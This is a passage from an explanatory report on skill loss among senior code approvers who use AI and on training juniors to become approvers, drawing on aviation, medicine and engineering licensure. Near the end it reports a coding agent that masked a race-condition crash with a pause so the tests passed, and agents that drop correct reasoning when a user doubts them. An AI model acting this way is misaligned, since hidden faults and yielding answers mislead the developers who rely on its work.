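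The Norwegian result doesn't prove that experts keep their skill either, because the confidence interval for the experienced group allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Together, the studies make a large, lasting loss among experienced endoscopists unlikely, but a smaller or temporary one is still possible. Like the Polish endoscopists, approvers go on using AI. They may also lose more practice, because an endoscopist with AI still handles the camera and searches the bowel, while an approver may have stopped writing code altogether.

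### Which skills to practise

An organisation can start by listing the skills an approver needs to catch harmful errors in each critical system, then cross off those she already practises in her normal work. For the payment code, the list might include working out a design from a request, tracing a payment through several services and diagnosing a failure from the logs. It can leave out remembering the exact syntax of a programming language, because automated tools catch most syntax errors.

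Work without AI assistance should include the planning as well as the typing. Many of the pilots in the 747 experiment practised with the autopilot off but left on the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Casner and colleagues concluded that this probably wasn't enough to keep the pilots' instrument skills sharp. A senior who types out a solution an agent planned is doing much the same thing. She can still use a search engine, the documentation and automated tests, but she should decide for herself what the change must do.

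| Skill | Practice | Starting interval |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a change and tracing its effects | A real change to the system, planned and written without AI | Half a day every two weeks |
| Finding the cause of a failure | An unfamiliar fault in a test copy of the system | Two hours every two months |
| Knowing how the AI tools behave | A task with a known answer, given to the current agent | After each major update |
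| Any of these after a long absence | One unaided change and one fault exercise | Before approving alone again |

### How often to schedule unaided work

These intervals are judgements, because no study establishes how much unaided work an approver needs. The 1971 experiment found serious losses after four months without practice, so the intervals should be much shorter than that. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, which for an approver might mean one small task a day.

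Aviation regulators also avoid specifying an amount of practice. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), an advisory document for airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), encourages pilots to fly manually when conditions permit, including whole departures and arrivals at least periodically. It warns against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them, and leaves the decision on each flight to the captain. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats this advice and adds that airlines should evaluate manual flying regularly and help pilots regain their skill after an absence. EASA (2013), the EU's aviation regulator, found that airline policies varied, with some requiring full automation except at take-off and landing and others encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

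For approvers, practising at a fixed interval is still better than leaving practice to individual choice. In the 747 experiment, 11 of the 16 pilots flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, and two of those also turned off the flight director. None practised the older form of navigation that nearly all of them then got wrong. People seem to practise what is convenient. The organisation can set a provisional interval and let the senior choose the task and the day. The senior can then avoid practising on an urgent checkout fix on the morning of a sale, much as a captain takes account of weather and traffic before turning off the autopilot.

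The Polish study suggests that the schedule alone may not be enough. Doctors did nearly half of the diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period without AI, which is far more unaided work than any employer is likely to give its approvers. If AI did cause the fall in detection, that much practice didn't prevent it. So the practice also needs feedback. A colleague who knows the payment system should review the unaided change and tell its author what she missed, including alternatives she never considered.

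### When a simulator will do

Some skills are hard to practise on real work because the occasion is too rare or a mistake would do too much harm. Bainbridge thought a primitive simulator was adequate for learning the basic behaviour of a process, but that people need a realistic one to develop fast, accurate reactions. To learn to recognise faults that show up as changes over time, they need a simulator that runs over time.

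In the online shop, a printed log may be enough for an exercise on one double charge. For an exercise on retries that pile up until the payment service fails, approvers need a running test copy of the system where they can watch the delays grow. Most approvers don't need the exercise to match the timing of a real failure second by second, unless they are also on call for outages.

The exercises have to be unfamiliar. In the 747 experiment, pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the failures no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults. The FAA warns that repetitive exercises may not reveal a pilot's true skill, and recommends including unexpected ones. Someone other than the approvers should therefore choose the fault and keep it secret.

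Bainbridge observed that people cannot simulate faults they have not imagined, so the exercises should teach general methods of diagnosis, such as checking one source of information against another. Approvers still need to work on real changes because this also keeps them up to date with how the system works.

### What the practice costs

If each of the four seniors in the earlier example spends half a day every two weeks on unaided work, that takes 8 hours a week in total. Taking those hours from their 32 hours of review would cut capacity from 64 changes a week to 48, too few for the 60 that arrive. The time has to come from their other work, and managers should show it separately in the schedule so that seniors don't spend it on reviews when the queue is long.

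When the senior works without AI, she loses only part of the output from those hours, because she still produces a useful change. The loss depends on how much faster she would have worked with AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised senior engineers' output by 42%. At that rate, four unaided hours produce as much as 2.8 hours with AI, so she loses the equivalent of 1.2 hours of AI-assisted work.

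| Output with AI, relative to unaided work | Hours lost per half-day | Share of a senior's working time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.42 times | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 2 times | 2.0 | 2.5% |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 4.5% |

Two-hour fault exercises every two months add about 0.6% of full-time working hours, plus the time to prepare them. The burden of practice and the temptation to drop it will both grow as the AI improves.

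Whether the practice is worth the time depends on how much skill it preserves, which nobody has measured for code reviewers. Suppose that without practice the approvers' detection rate would fall from 80% to 60%. With three harmful errors a week among the 60 critical changes, about 31 more would escape each year. Practice would take 416 hours a year from other work, assuming the half-days produced nothing useful themselves. That is about 13 hours for each additional error caught if practice prevented the whole fall, or about 130 hours if it prevented only a tenth. Spending 130 hours per error may be worthwhile only where an error would do serious harm, so approvers of critical systems should get the practice time first.

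## How junior staff learn judgement and what AI assistance changes

Practice can only preserve a skill an approver already has. Today's seniors learned theirs mostly through years of routine work, which AI assistance and sign-off rules change in different ways.

### How routine work teaches judgement

Judgement means deciding well when no rule or test settles the question. A junior developer can look up how to write a payment retry, but not whether a retry is safe with this payment company. Suppose the online shop has no AI tools yet and asks her to fix the checkout fault.

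She begins by attempting a fix, which means working out why the checkout fails, thinking of possible remedies and committing to one. Her choice rests on a prediction that sending the payment again will make the failed orders go through and do no harm.

The prediction is wrong, because a late reply can lead to a double charge. She might find this out from a failing test within minutes, a colleague's question the next day or a customer's complaint two weeks later. Early feedback is easier to connect with the decision that caused the problem. A colleague can also explain what she overlooked, which is often unclear from a failing test.

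She then helps to refund the customers, explains the mistake to her manager and rewrites the retry to give each payment a unique reference, so the payment company can ignore repeats. A failed test looks much the same whether the fault is a misaligned button or a double charge. A day of refunds teaches her that the double charge matters more, and she will probably ask about late responses the next time someone proposes a retry.

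In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, Beane (2020) argues that people learn new skills by struggling near the limit of their ability and recovering from mistakes with little help. He cites a 2011 Accenture survey in which only one in five workers had learned a new job skill through formal training in the previous five years.

Routine work is an inefficient way to learn. The fiftieth similar fix teaches juniors very little, and some of what they learn comes from mistakes that hurt customers. A company could probably hand much of this work to AI without harming its juniors' development, if they still made the attempts and mistakes that teach them something.

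### What AI drafting removes and what the sign-off rule removes

| Step | Effect of AI drafting | Effect of a senior sign-off rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting | The agent chooses the solution | None |
| Erring | The agent makes most of the errors and fixes many before the junior sees them | None before submission |
| Getting feedback | Comments are about the agent's choices | Often more comments on the code, but none on the decision to release it |
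| Bearing the consequence | She may feel less responsible for code she didn't write | Fewer errors reach customers, and the approver shares responsibility for those that do |

A junior who gives the checkout fault to an agent may never form her own expectation. If the approver then asks about the late answer, the junior learns a fact about payments but doesn't find out whether she would have thought of it herself.

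Under the sign-off rule, a junior still makes her own attempt, but she no longer decides whether to release it. Any compulsory review, including Google's, does this to some extent. But a seniority requirement also stops juniors and mid-level staff from approving each other's changes. A junior who submits two changes a week for five years will have submitted about 500 and approved none. When she becomes an approver, she'll have no record of changes she wrongly approved or refused.

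The rule can also help the junior learn. If 5% of her 500 changes contain a harmful error and approvers catch 80% of those, she will get comments on 20 errors and see five reach customers. She may learn as much from a good comment as from an outage, with far less harm. But she will learn less from "add a payment reference" than from a question that makes her work out why the payment needs one, and she may learn nothing if the approver fixes the code without telling her.

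An organisation that introduces AI drafting and the senior sign-off rule at the same time can't tell from its juniors' progress which one is holding them back. The remedies differ because AI drafting means juniors attempt less of the work themselves, while the rule means they make fewer of the decisions.

### A trial with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the effect of AI assistance alone. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. They recruited 52 developers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone could search the web.

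Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs. One printed a timer while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones. Without AI, participants then took a 14-question quiz on finding bugs, reading code and explaining the library's main concepts.

According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.010), and the AI group scored lower at every level of coding experience.

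The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. However, everyone with AI completed the second program, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Some of these errors, such as never waiting for an operation to finish, came from misunderstanding the Trio library, and nobody could fix them without learning how it worked. The two groups' quiz scores differed most on the debugging questions. This fits the idea that people learn by making errors and resolving them, but the researchers didn't vary the number of errors separately from AI access, and they hadn't planned the comparison by type of question.

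From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways in which participants used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
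| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69% (weighted by group size), roughly the same as people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions made many errors, fixed them without help and still finished quickly.

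Participants chose how to use the assistant, though, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable to begin with. The groups were also tiny. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it, so making juniors work more slowly probably won't help unless they also think more.

The trial is weaker evidence about juniors than its publicity suggests. Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. They spent about an hour on a library they didn't need to know, for a flat fee, and took the quiz straight afterwards. The trial can't show whether a junior who uses AI for three years ends up with worse judgement. Shen and Tamkin didn't test coding agents, but they plausibly expect them to reduce learning more than the chat assistant did, because agents require even less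 input from the developer.

Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines practice records from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Newer users attempt problems fewer times and retry less often when debugging, which would fit with AI helping them, but the records can't establish that AI is the cause. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior developers. Most said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading, searching and trial and error, and one feared never becoming as good as programmers who grew up without it. Others protected themselves with rules, such as "I don't use any function I haven't understood the reason for".

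### Experiments in which AI helped people learn

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to AI improved learning. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use AI, and about 70% of them did. Everyone then took a test, and returned a week later to take another test and write another essay, all without AI.

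| | AI forbidden | AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 53.9% |

Graders also gave higher ratings to the later essays of students in the AI group. The benefit again depended on how people used the tool. Most of the group used it as a tutor and kept their gains. Those who had it write for them submitted better essays on the first day, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students who were never given AI.

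Both experiments gave participants GPT-4o, so the model can't explain why their results differ, but the instructions and pay might. Contractor and Reyes told students their main task was to learn, and paid them according to how well they did. Shen and Tamkin told developers to finish as fast as possible and paid everyone the same. A junior with a deadline is in much the same position as the developers, even if her employer hopes she will use AI as a tutor.

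The tests also measured different things. The students answered five multiple-choice questions about facts and mechanisms, whereas the developers had to find faults in code for many of their questions. An AI explanation may teach people how carbon capture works without teaching them to spot a dangerous retry in code.

Other trials support the result of the student experiment. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) found a benefit when instructors designed the AI tool. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses a trial in which law students who used AI early in a legal analysis did better in later stages, even without it. However, Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the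 later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the seniors already knew enough to see why a draft was good.

The strongest evidence from an ordinary workplace comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested what to tell customers. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

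Agents kept some of this improvement when the assistant unexpectedly went down, and were still more productive than before they had it. These lasting gains were largest among those who had used it longest and followed its suggestions most closely, which is evidence that people learn something from following AI advice.

A likely reason is that support agents who use AI still go through most of the learning process. An agent decides whether to use each suggestion, often sees within minutes whether it solves the customer's problem, and may meet the same problem again that afternoon. A developer, by contrast, may not find out for weeks that a retry is faulty, and may not write another for a year. So the result is good evidence that AI can teach people to handle common cases, but weaker evidence that it can teach them to spot the rare failures that an approver has to catch.

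People can also learn an AI system's mistakes. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) use "mis-skilling" to mean acquiring a flawed skill that passes for real learning. They cite an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate at diagnosis than having no explanation, and the students' confidence stopped matching their accuracy. A junior who asks the agent why the retry is safe is using it as a tutor, as the successful learners in both experiments did. If its answer is fluent but wrong, she has no way to know, and a senior who asks about late answers may be the only person who corrects her.

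### Whether review still teaches

Senior sign-off could make up for some of what juniors lose to AI drafting, because it brings them regular comments from someone who knows more. But in Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% of reviewers agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before AI-assisted coding, while 19% disagreed. Half said that review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, and 28% disagreed. Forty-four percent of respondents said that authors had become less likely to discuss a design before writing the code, and 20% disagreed.

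One reviewer told the researchers that instead of building better engineers, "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs". The reviewer writes a comment, the code's author pastes it into an AI tool, and the tool improves the code without anyone learning from the comment.

These answers came from reviewers, who can't be sure how much the authors learned. Of the respondents, 32% said they saw the same kinds of mistakes across changes less often, and 24% said they saw them more often. That would be odd if authors had stopped learning altogether, but the reason may only be that AI tools don't make the mistakes people used to repeat.

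*Verification-Conditioned Use* offers some hope. In 12 of its 13 interviews, juniors no longer asked seniors how to write something or which library to choose, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and system design, which are closer to what an approver needs to know. Seniors who answer fewer syntax questions have more time to discuss these subjects, unless they spend that time on reviews.

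The survey suggests that AI drafting weakens the main way a sign-off rule could help juniors learn. It doesn't show that requiring approval makes juniors learn less from review, because it measured changes since AI-assisted coding arrived.

### Surgeons who no longer need help

A senior with capable AI may not need a junior's work. The da Vinci robot has already had this effect in surgery. Its four arms hold the instruments while a surgeon controls them from a console about 15 feet away.

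*Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (Beane, 2018) describes two years of observing robotic and traditional operations at five US hospitals, followed by interviews at 13 others. In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs help with most of the work from a resident, a doctor training as a surgeon, so the resident gets practice at every operation. With the robot, the senior surgeon can do almost everything alone. Residents cleared smoke and fluid from the patient or sat at a second console, watching and waiting for a turn.

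*Beyond safety* (2015), an earlier article by Beane on Robohub, reports that residents at the hospitals he visited spent 5 to 10 percent as much time operating in robotic surgery as in open surgery. The practice they did get was also worse, because seniors corrected them constantly in front of the team and took back control when they slipped. Residents can keep working after a correction in open surgery, but can only watch once they lose the robot's console.

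Beane's paper *Shadow Learning* (2018) reports that only a minority became competent, and that they did so by three unofficial means:

- Some specialised in robotics early, at the expense of general training. They could be badly prepared if something went wrong and they had to open the patient up.
- Some practised on simulators and studied recorded operations in their spare time. One resident watched an hour-long video about 200 times. But many public recordings showed operations in which nothing had gone wrong, and some seniors said the simulators included too few complications.
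- Some found places to operate with little supervision, often against hospital policy. One way was to work under a surgeon who was running several operations at once.

The last of these let residents make errors and recover from them, as Beane explains in SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). It also exposed patients to beginners. Seniors gave more console time to residents who already operated well, so those residents advanced partly by taking practice time from the others. Yet all of them finished their training legally entitled to perform robotic surgery. An organisation that chooses approvers by job grade could likewise promote people who have mostly watched others make decisions.

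The surgical robot in Beane's study makes no decisions and drafts nothing, so the study is not evidence about whether people learn from AI's suggestions. Beane also relied on senior surgeons to say which trainees were performing well. The study is still a useful precedent because the robot changed the senior surgeons' incentives. Similarly, a senior engineer who can have an agent fix the checkout in ten minutes has little reason to spend an hour helping a junior do it.

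### Separating the technology from the approval rule

Accountability alone, without the new technology, didn't keep surgical trainees from getting practice. Senior surgeons were responsible for the patient in open surgery too, but residents still got plenty of practice because the seniors needed their help to operate.

The robot's second console let a senior hand control to a resident at any moment, but it didn't noticeably increase residents' operating time at the hospitals Beane visited. He points out that it is hard to hand the controls to a beginner when you are responsible for the patient's safety. It is also slow. He watched an expert remove lymph nodes in ten minutes and a resident struggle with the same task for forty. The robot made the resident's help optional, and accountability and time pressure gave seniors reasons to do without it.

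A senior sign-off rule could have the same effect, because it makes a named person answer for each change. This is only an analogy, since no published study appears to have isolated the rule's effect on learning. To do that, researchers would have to vary AI assistance and senior approval separately, then test everyone's unaided judgement months later. Shen and Tamkin varied only the AI, and nobody had to approve their participants' code. In Beane's study, a senior surgeon was accountable for every operation, so accountability did not vary there either.

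The closest comparison is an investment bank that Callen Anthony studied and Beane describes in his 2020 article. Junior analysts there pulled financial reports from automated systems and passed them to senior partners, who interpreted the company valuations. The bank's unstated reasons for dividing the work this way were to keep juniors from making mistakes close to the client and to save the partners from having to explain things. These are also reasons to have AI agents draft work and senior staff make the decisions.

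One group ignored the arrangement, and its juniors worked on the analysis alongside the partners. The work took longer, and the juniors introduced mistakes that were hard to catch. But they learned how to manage a whole valuation, while analysts elsewhere in the bank mostly learned to fetch data. Both groups used automated tools, so the difference in learning came mainly from whether juniors took part in the judgement.

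This isn't a clean test either. The group chose to work this way, so its members may have been keener than others to teach and learn. The bank's usual arrangement also kept juniors out of the analysis, whereas a sign-off rule lets them attempt a change before a senior judges it. A sign-off rule should therefore harm juniors' learning less than the bank's arrangement did, unless they only pass along what an agent wrote and so do no more analysis than the bank's juniors who fetched data.

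Working together also improved the checking. The group discovered that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. The bank might never have learned this if the juniors had only fetched the reports.

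## Training junior staff to become approvers

Juniors in one group at the investment bank learned to manage a valuation only because the group ignored the bank's usual division of work. Licensed engineering and medicine, by contrast, have rules that set out what a trainee has to do before she may approve work on her own.

### What an engineer's seal certifies

Each US state licenses its own professional engineers. The state boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes model rules for them to adopt. A licensed engineer seals, signs and dates final drawings, calculations and reports before they go to a client or public agency. Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), she uses the seal to certify that she did the work herself or was in "responsible charge" of it.

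To have been in responsible charge of work, a licensed professional must meet four conditions and document that she did. The client must have brought the request to her or her firm. She must have supervised the preparation of the documents and contributed to them before they were complete. She must have reviewed the final version. She must also have had the authority to make any necessary changes and used it. She may not seal work outside her areas of competence, however senior she is.

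The rules are especially strict about work that an engineer takes over from someone else. If the original engineer becomes unavailable, a successor can take responsible charge only by performing all the professional services herself, including the calculations, though she doesn't have to redo the drafting. A senior who first sees the payment retry in a finished pull request is in a similar position, but a typical sign-off rule lets her approve it after reading it. To meet the engineering standard, she would have to work out for herself what the change must handle, or get involved before the agent started. That would take far longer than a 30-minute review, so it is realistic only for the most dangerous changes.

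NCEES's *Policy Manual* (2025) applies the same principle to AI. It tells engineers to check AI output independently before anyone relies on it, and not to use AI to practise outside their competence.

### The years before an engineer may seal

NCEES recommends four years of experience for applicants with an accredited engineering degree, six for those with an engineering technology degree and eight for those with a degree in a related science. Some boards also license people without a degree, and for them the figure is 20 years. These numbers look like conventions rather than measurements of how long people take to become good at catching errors.

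The model rules also require the experience to be progressive, meaning that the quality of the work and the applicant's responsibility increase, and a licensed engineer should normally supervise it. Applicants need five references and must pass examinations. According to NCEES's newsletter, *Licensure Exchange* (2024), the supervisor vouches for the quality of the experience and confirms that it shows the applicant can take responsible charge. Iowa's rules, as published by the Iowa Legislature (2025), go further and require the supervised experience to include professional judgement, review and the obligations of responsible charge, so applicants there have to practise something like the approver's job before they get it.

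### How residents gain independence

A resident is a qualified doctor training in a specialty. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits US residency programmes, requires them to use set levels of supervision. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements Section VI Implementation Dates* (2017) gives the purpose of these levels as "graded authority and responsibility".

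| Level | Where the supervising doctor is |
|---|---|
| Direct supervision | With the resident and patient, or watching live by video link |
| Indirect supervision | Elsewhere, but immediately available to advise or take over direct supervision |
| Oversight | Available to review the care afterwards and give feedback |

The level of supervision can differ from one task to another. A resident might close a wound while the surgeon is down the corridor, but remove a gall bladder only with the surgeon beside her. The programme's director and teaching doctors decide how much independence each resident gets. New York Medical College's *GME Policy on Supervision of Residents* requires supervisors to stay with a resident long enough to assess her competence and delegate accordingly.

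Residents also learn to supervise. A programme can delegate a supervisory role in patient care to them, and Louisiana State University allows more senior residents to supervise first-year residents.

These rules don't guarantee competent doctors. The surgical residents Beane observed presumably trained under the same levels, yet most finished without becoming competent with the robot. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) also mention a major revision that is still under way.

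### What a bare sign-off rule lacks

A sign-off rule on its own sets who may approve work but not how anyone becomes an approver. The junior in the earlier example, who submitted 500 changes in five years and approved none, would go from no authority to full authority on the day of her promotion. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide which approvals she is ready for, nor does it let her act first and hear a senior's criticism afterwards, as a resident does under oversight.

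The rule also does not require the approver to take part before the work is complete. This matters for training because a senior who joins early can ask the junior what might go wrong while there is still time to change the design.

### Preceptorship

Software engineers mostly work without a licence, so an employer that wants a system for training approvers has to build its own. *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, an April 2026 article by Russinovich and Hanselman in *Communications of the ACM*, proposes adapting nursing's preceptor system, in which experienced practitioners train newcomers on the job. Both men work at Microsoft, Russinovich as chief technology officer of its Azure cloud business. Hanselman got the idea from his wife's training as a student nurse, according to LeadDev's *A model for growing the next generation of developers* (2026).

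Each preceptor would take on three to five early-career developers in a real product team for at least a year. The learners would help prompt the AI and debug and review its code, so they could see how an expert decides what to trust. Hanselman told LeadDev that he wants preceptors and learners to treat each other as equals, so learners feel free to ask questions.

With a learner, the AI tool would ask how she would approach the problem before it wrote any code. It would then explain its choices, quiz her on them and keep track of her strengths and weaknesses. For the checkout fault, it might ask what could have happened to a payment that got no reply. Preceptors could read the chat logs to find gaps in a learner's knowledge, but a learner who knows her preceptor will read every question may stop asking the naive ones.

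The article gives no way to measure the seniors' teaching. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* reports that the two want companies to measure and pay for mentoring as they would any other important work. Hanselman has said the goal is to measure seniors' "human impact" alongside their product impact, but that goal doesn't specify what to count. An employer could count how many of a preceptor's learners earn approval rights and how many errors those learners later let through. Someone other than the preceptor should then decide when a learner is ready, or preceptors will have a reason to pass people early.

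There is almost no direct evidence that preceptorship works in software. The article's examples show AI agents making mistakes that an inexperienced developer might accept, which is evidence that the problem exists but not that preceptorship solves it. The ratio and duration the article gives are estimates. Microsoft is running pilots, according to InfoQ, but doesn't seem to have published results. The earlier experiments on using AI as a tutor give weak, indirect support for the proposed learner's mode.

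If each learner needs two hours of a preceptor's time a week, four learners need eight hours. Each of the four seniors in the queue example spends that much time on reviews. Russinovich and Hanselman accept that learners reduce a team's capacity at first.

### Work reserved for learners

LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, labels some tasks "good first issue" for newcomers. Its *AI Tool Use Policy* forbids anyone, newcomer or not, to use AI tools to fix them. LLVM's reason is that these tasks are rarely urgent and exist to help newcomers get to know the code, so automating them wastes that opportunity and adds little value. Baeder (2025) added the ban in December 2025 with *Forbid AI use for "good first issue" issues*, and it was still in the documentation for LLVM's August 2026 release.

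On other tasks, LLVM, much like Chromium, lets contributors use AI if they review the output themselves and can answer questions about it. Its policy advises newcomers to start with small changes they fully understand, and warns that passing a reviewer's feedback to an AI model "doesn't help anyone grow".

The ban keeps AI off beginner tasks, but experienced developers may still do them by hand. Like any rule triggered by AI use, it also relies on developers to be honest. LLVM doesn't report whether more newcomers have stayed since the ban. Even so, an employer can easily copy the idea by setting aside tasks that can wait a week. The checkout fault wouldn't qualify while it was stopping customers from paying, but an old fault in the gift-card page might.

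DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, argues that if agents take over routine work, scientific institutions will also need deliberate ways to develop juniors' judgement. One suggestion he cites, drawn from aviation and nuclear control, is to build "manual gates" into automated work, which are steps a person must do by hand to keep up the skill.

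### A sequence of approval rights

An organisation can combine these ideas in a sequence that gives juniors authority as they show that they can use it.

| Stage | What the junior does | What the approver does |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided work | Plans and writes small changes without AI | Reviews them and asks what could go wrong |
| Blind review | Judges AI work, in writing, before seeing any other verdict | Reviews the same work as usual |
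| Comparison | Explains each difference between the two verdicts | Explains her own reasons and records who was right |
| Low-risk approval | Approves easily reversed changes alone | Rereads a sample afterwards |
| Wider rights | Approves changes to one more system at a time | Decides from the record, system by system |

The junior starts with unaided work to gain her own experience of how code fails. She should continue it through the later stages, for the same reason that seniors need it.

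In a blind review, the junior states whether she would approve the change and names any fault she finds. She must do this before seeing the AI reviewer's or the senior's comments. The simplest method is to give her a copy of the pull request without those comments. Her verdict doesn't affect the release, so nobody has to wait for it.

A junior who compares her verdict with the approver's gets feedback that a rule alone would not give her. The approver also benefits, because a careful junior will sometimes find a fault the approver missed.

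### One junior's record

The numbers in this example are invented. A junior at the online shop spends her first six months writing 40 small changes without AI. Reviewers find harmful errors in six of the first 20 and two of the last 20.

Over the next six months, she does 120 blind reviews of AI-written changes, about five a week.

| | Approver approved | Approver refused |
|---|---|---|
| Junior approved | 107 | 2 |
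| Junior refused | 8 | 3 |

The junior agreed with the approver on 110 of the 120 changes, or 92%. But the approver approved 115 of them, so a junior who approved everything unread would have agreed 96% of the time. The agreement rate is useless as a test, and the shop should look at the ten disagreements instead. The approver alone refused two changes, including the payment retry, and was right about both. The junior alone refused eight, was right about one, and had misunderstood the other seven.

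The two reviewers found six harmful errors between them, and the junior caught four. Six is too few to judge her by, because someone who catches only 40% of errors in the long run would still catch at least four out of six about 18% of the time.

The shop therefore also gives her 60 old changes, half of which contain a known harmful error. She finds 24 of the 30 errors and wrongly refuses three of the 30 sound changes. Someone who finds 60% of errors in the long run would find at least 24 of 30 only about 2% of the time. This is much better evidence, but it probably overstates her ability, because known errors are the ones somebody managed to find, and people look harder when half of what they read is faulty.

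Where she missed errors matters more than how many she missed in total. She found only four of the eight errors in the payment code, but 20 of the 22 in the rest of the shop's code. So the shop lets her approve low-risk changes to the catalogue and help pages, but keeps her on blind reviews for payments.

Over the next six months, she approves or refuses 150 low-risk changes alone. Seven harmful errors come to light, and she caught five of them. A customer reports one of the two she missed, a link to the wrong returns form, and a senior finds the other by rereading a sample of the changes. Colleagues reverse both changes within the hour, and she works out how she missed the errors. Seven errors are not enough to judge how good she is either, but she has now dealt with the consequences of her own approvals.

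She can then approve any change to the catalogue. She also spends six months working with the payment team and takes a new set of payment cases, in which she finds 16 of 20 errors. The shop makes her one of the two approvers each payment change needs. This has taken two years, but another junior might need four, or never reach this point.

This adds only a little over three hours to seniors' work in six months if each of the ten disagreements takes 20 minutes to discuss. Someone also has to assemble the old cases, but the shop can reuse them for other juniors as long as nobody passes on the answers.

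### How the sequence can fail

The most likely failure is that seniors have no time even for this. Their teaching hours, like their practice time, have to come out of work other than reviewing, because the four seniors in the queue example would fall behind if each gave up even one review hour a week. Some seniors may also be unwilling to teach. One commenter quoted by InfoQ feared that seniors would refuse to mentor people who might replace them, which is a reason to make teaching count towards pay and promotion.

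Juniors may also copy the AI's review. Suppose the AI reviewer in the example had caught 21 of the 30 known errors. A junior who copied it would score 70%, which looks respectable, but she would miss the other nine errors, which are the ones for which the shop most needs a human approver. The shop should therefore score those nine separately. If the junior in the example found five of them, she was doing some of her own thinking. An approver can also ask her to explain a verdict aloud, without the tool.

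The third failure is promoting people by years served, which is tempting because years are easy to count and hard to dispute. Even in engineering, years of experience are only one of several requirements, and NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) raises the possibility of judging competence by portfolios of work, verified projects, peer assessment and evidence of decision-making. One of NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) would let people register directly for the professional examination. Many jurisdictions already let them take it before they complete their years of experience. A company could likewise let juniors attempt the case sets whenever they feel ready.

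Time served still matters because some faults take months to appear, so a junior with a perfect record after six weeks may have approved several. Her record can also be misleading if she chooses easy changes or a friendly senior grades her decisions. A sensible rule would set a minimum period, assign her cases instead of letting her choose them, and have someone outside her team grade a sample, but it would never grant approval rights for length of service alone.

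### Starting juniors as supervisors of AI

Some people would skip the unaided work and train juniors from the start to supervise AI. One commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that hiring juniors no longer makes financial sense unless companies train them to oversee AI output, a skill that computer science degrees don't teach. The job may be moving that way. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of jobs in which AI does most of the routine work and the person mainly validates it. Juniors would also see more cases. At five blind reviews a week, a junior judges about 250 changes a year, compared with the 100 she would write at two a week.

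The objection is that juniors can't yet judge the work. In one of Russinovich and Hanselman's examples, a program was crashing because of a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations happens first. The agent added a short pause, which can hide the crash without removing its cause. A junior might accept this because the tests now pass. Questioning the agent wouldn't reliably help her. This agent admitted its mistake when challenged, but Russinovich and Hanselman warn that agents also give up correct reasoning when a user doubts it, so she would already need to know the answer to tell whether the agent was right to back down.

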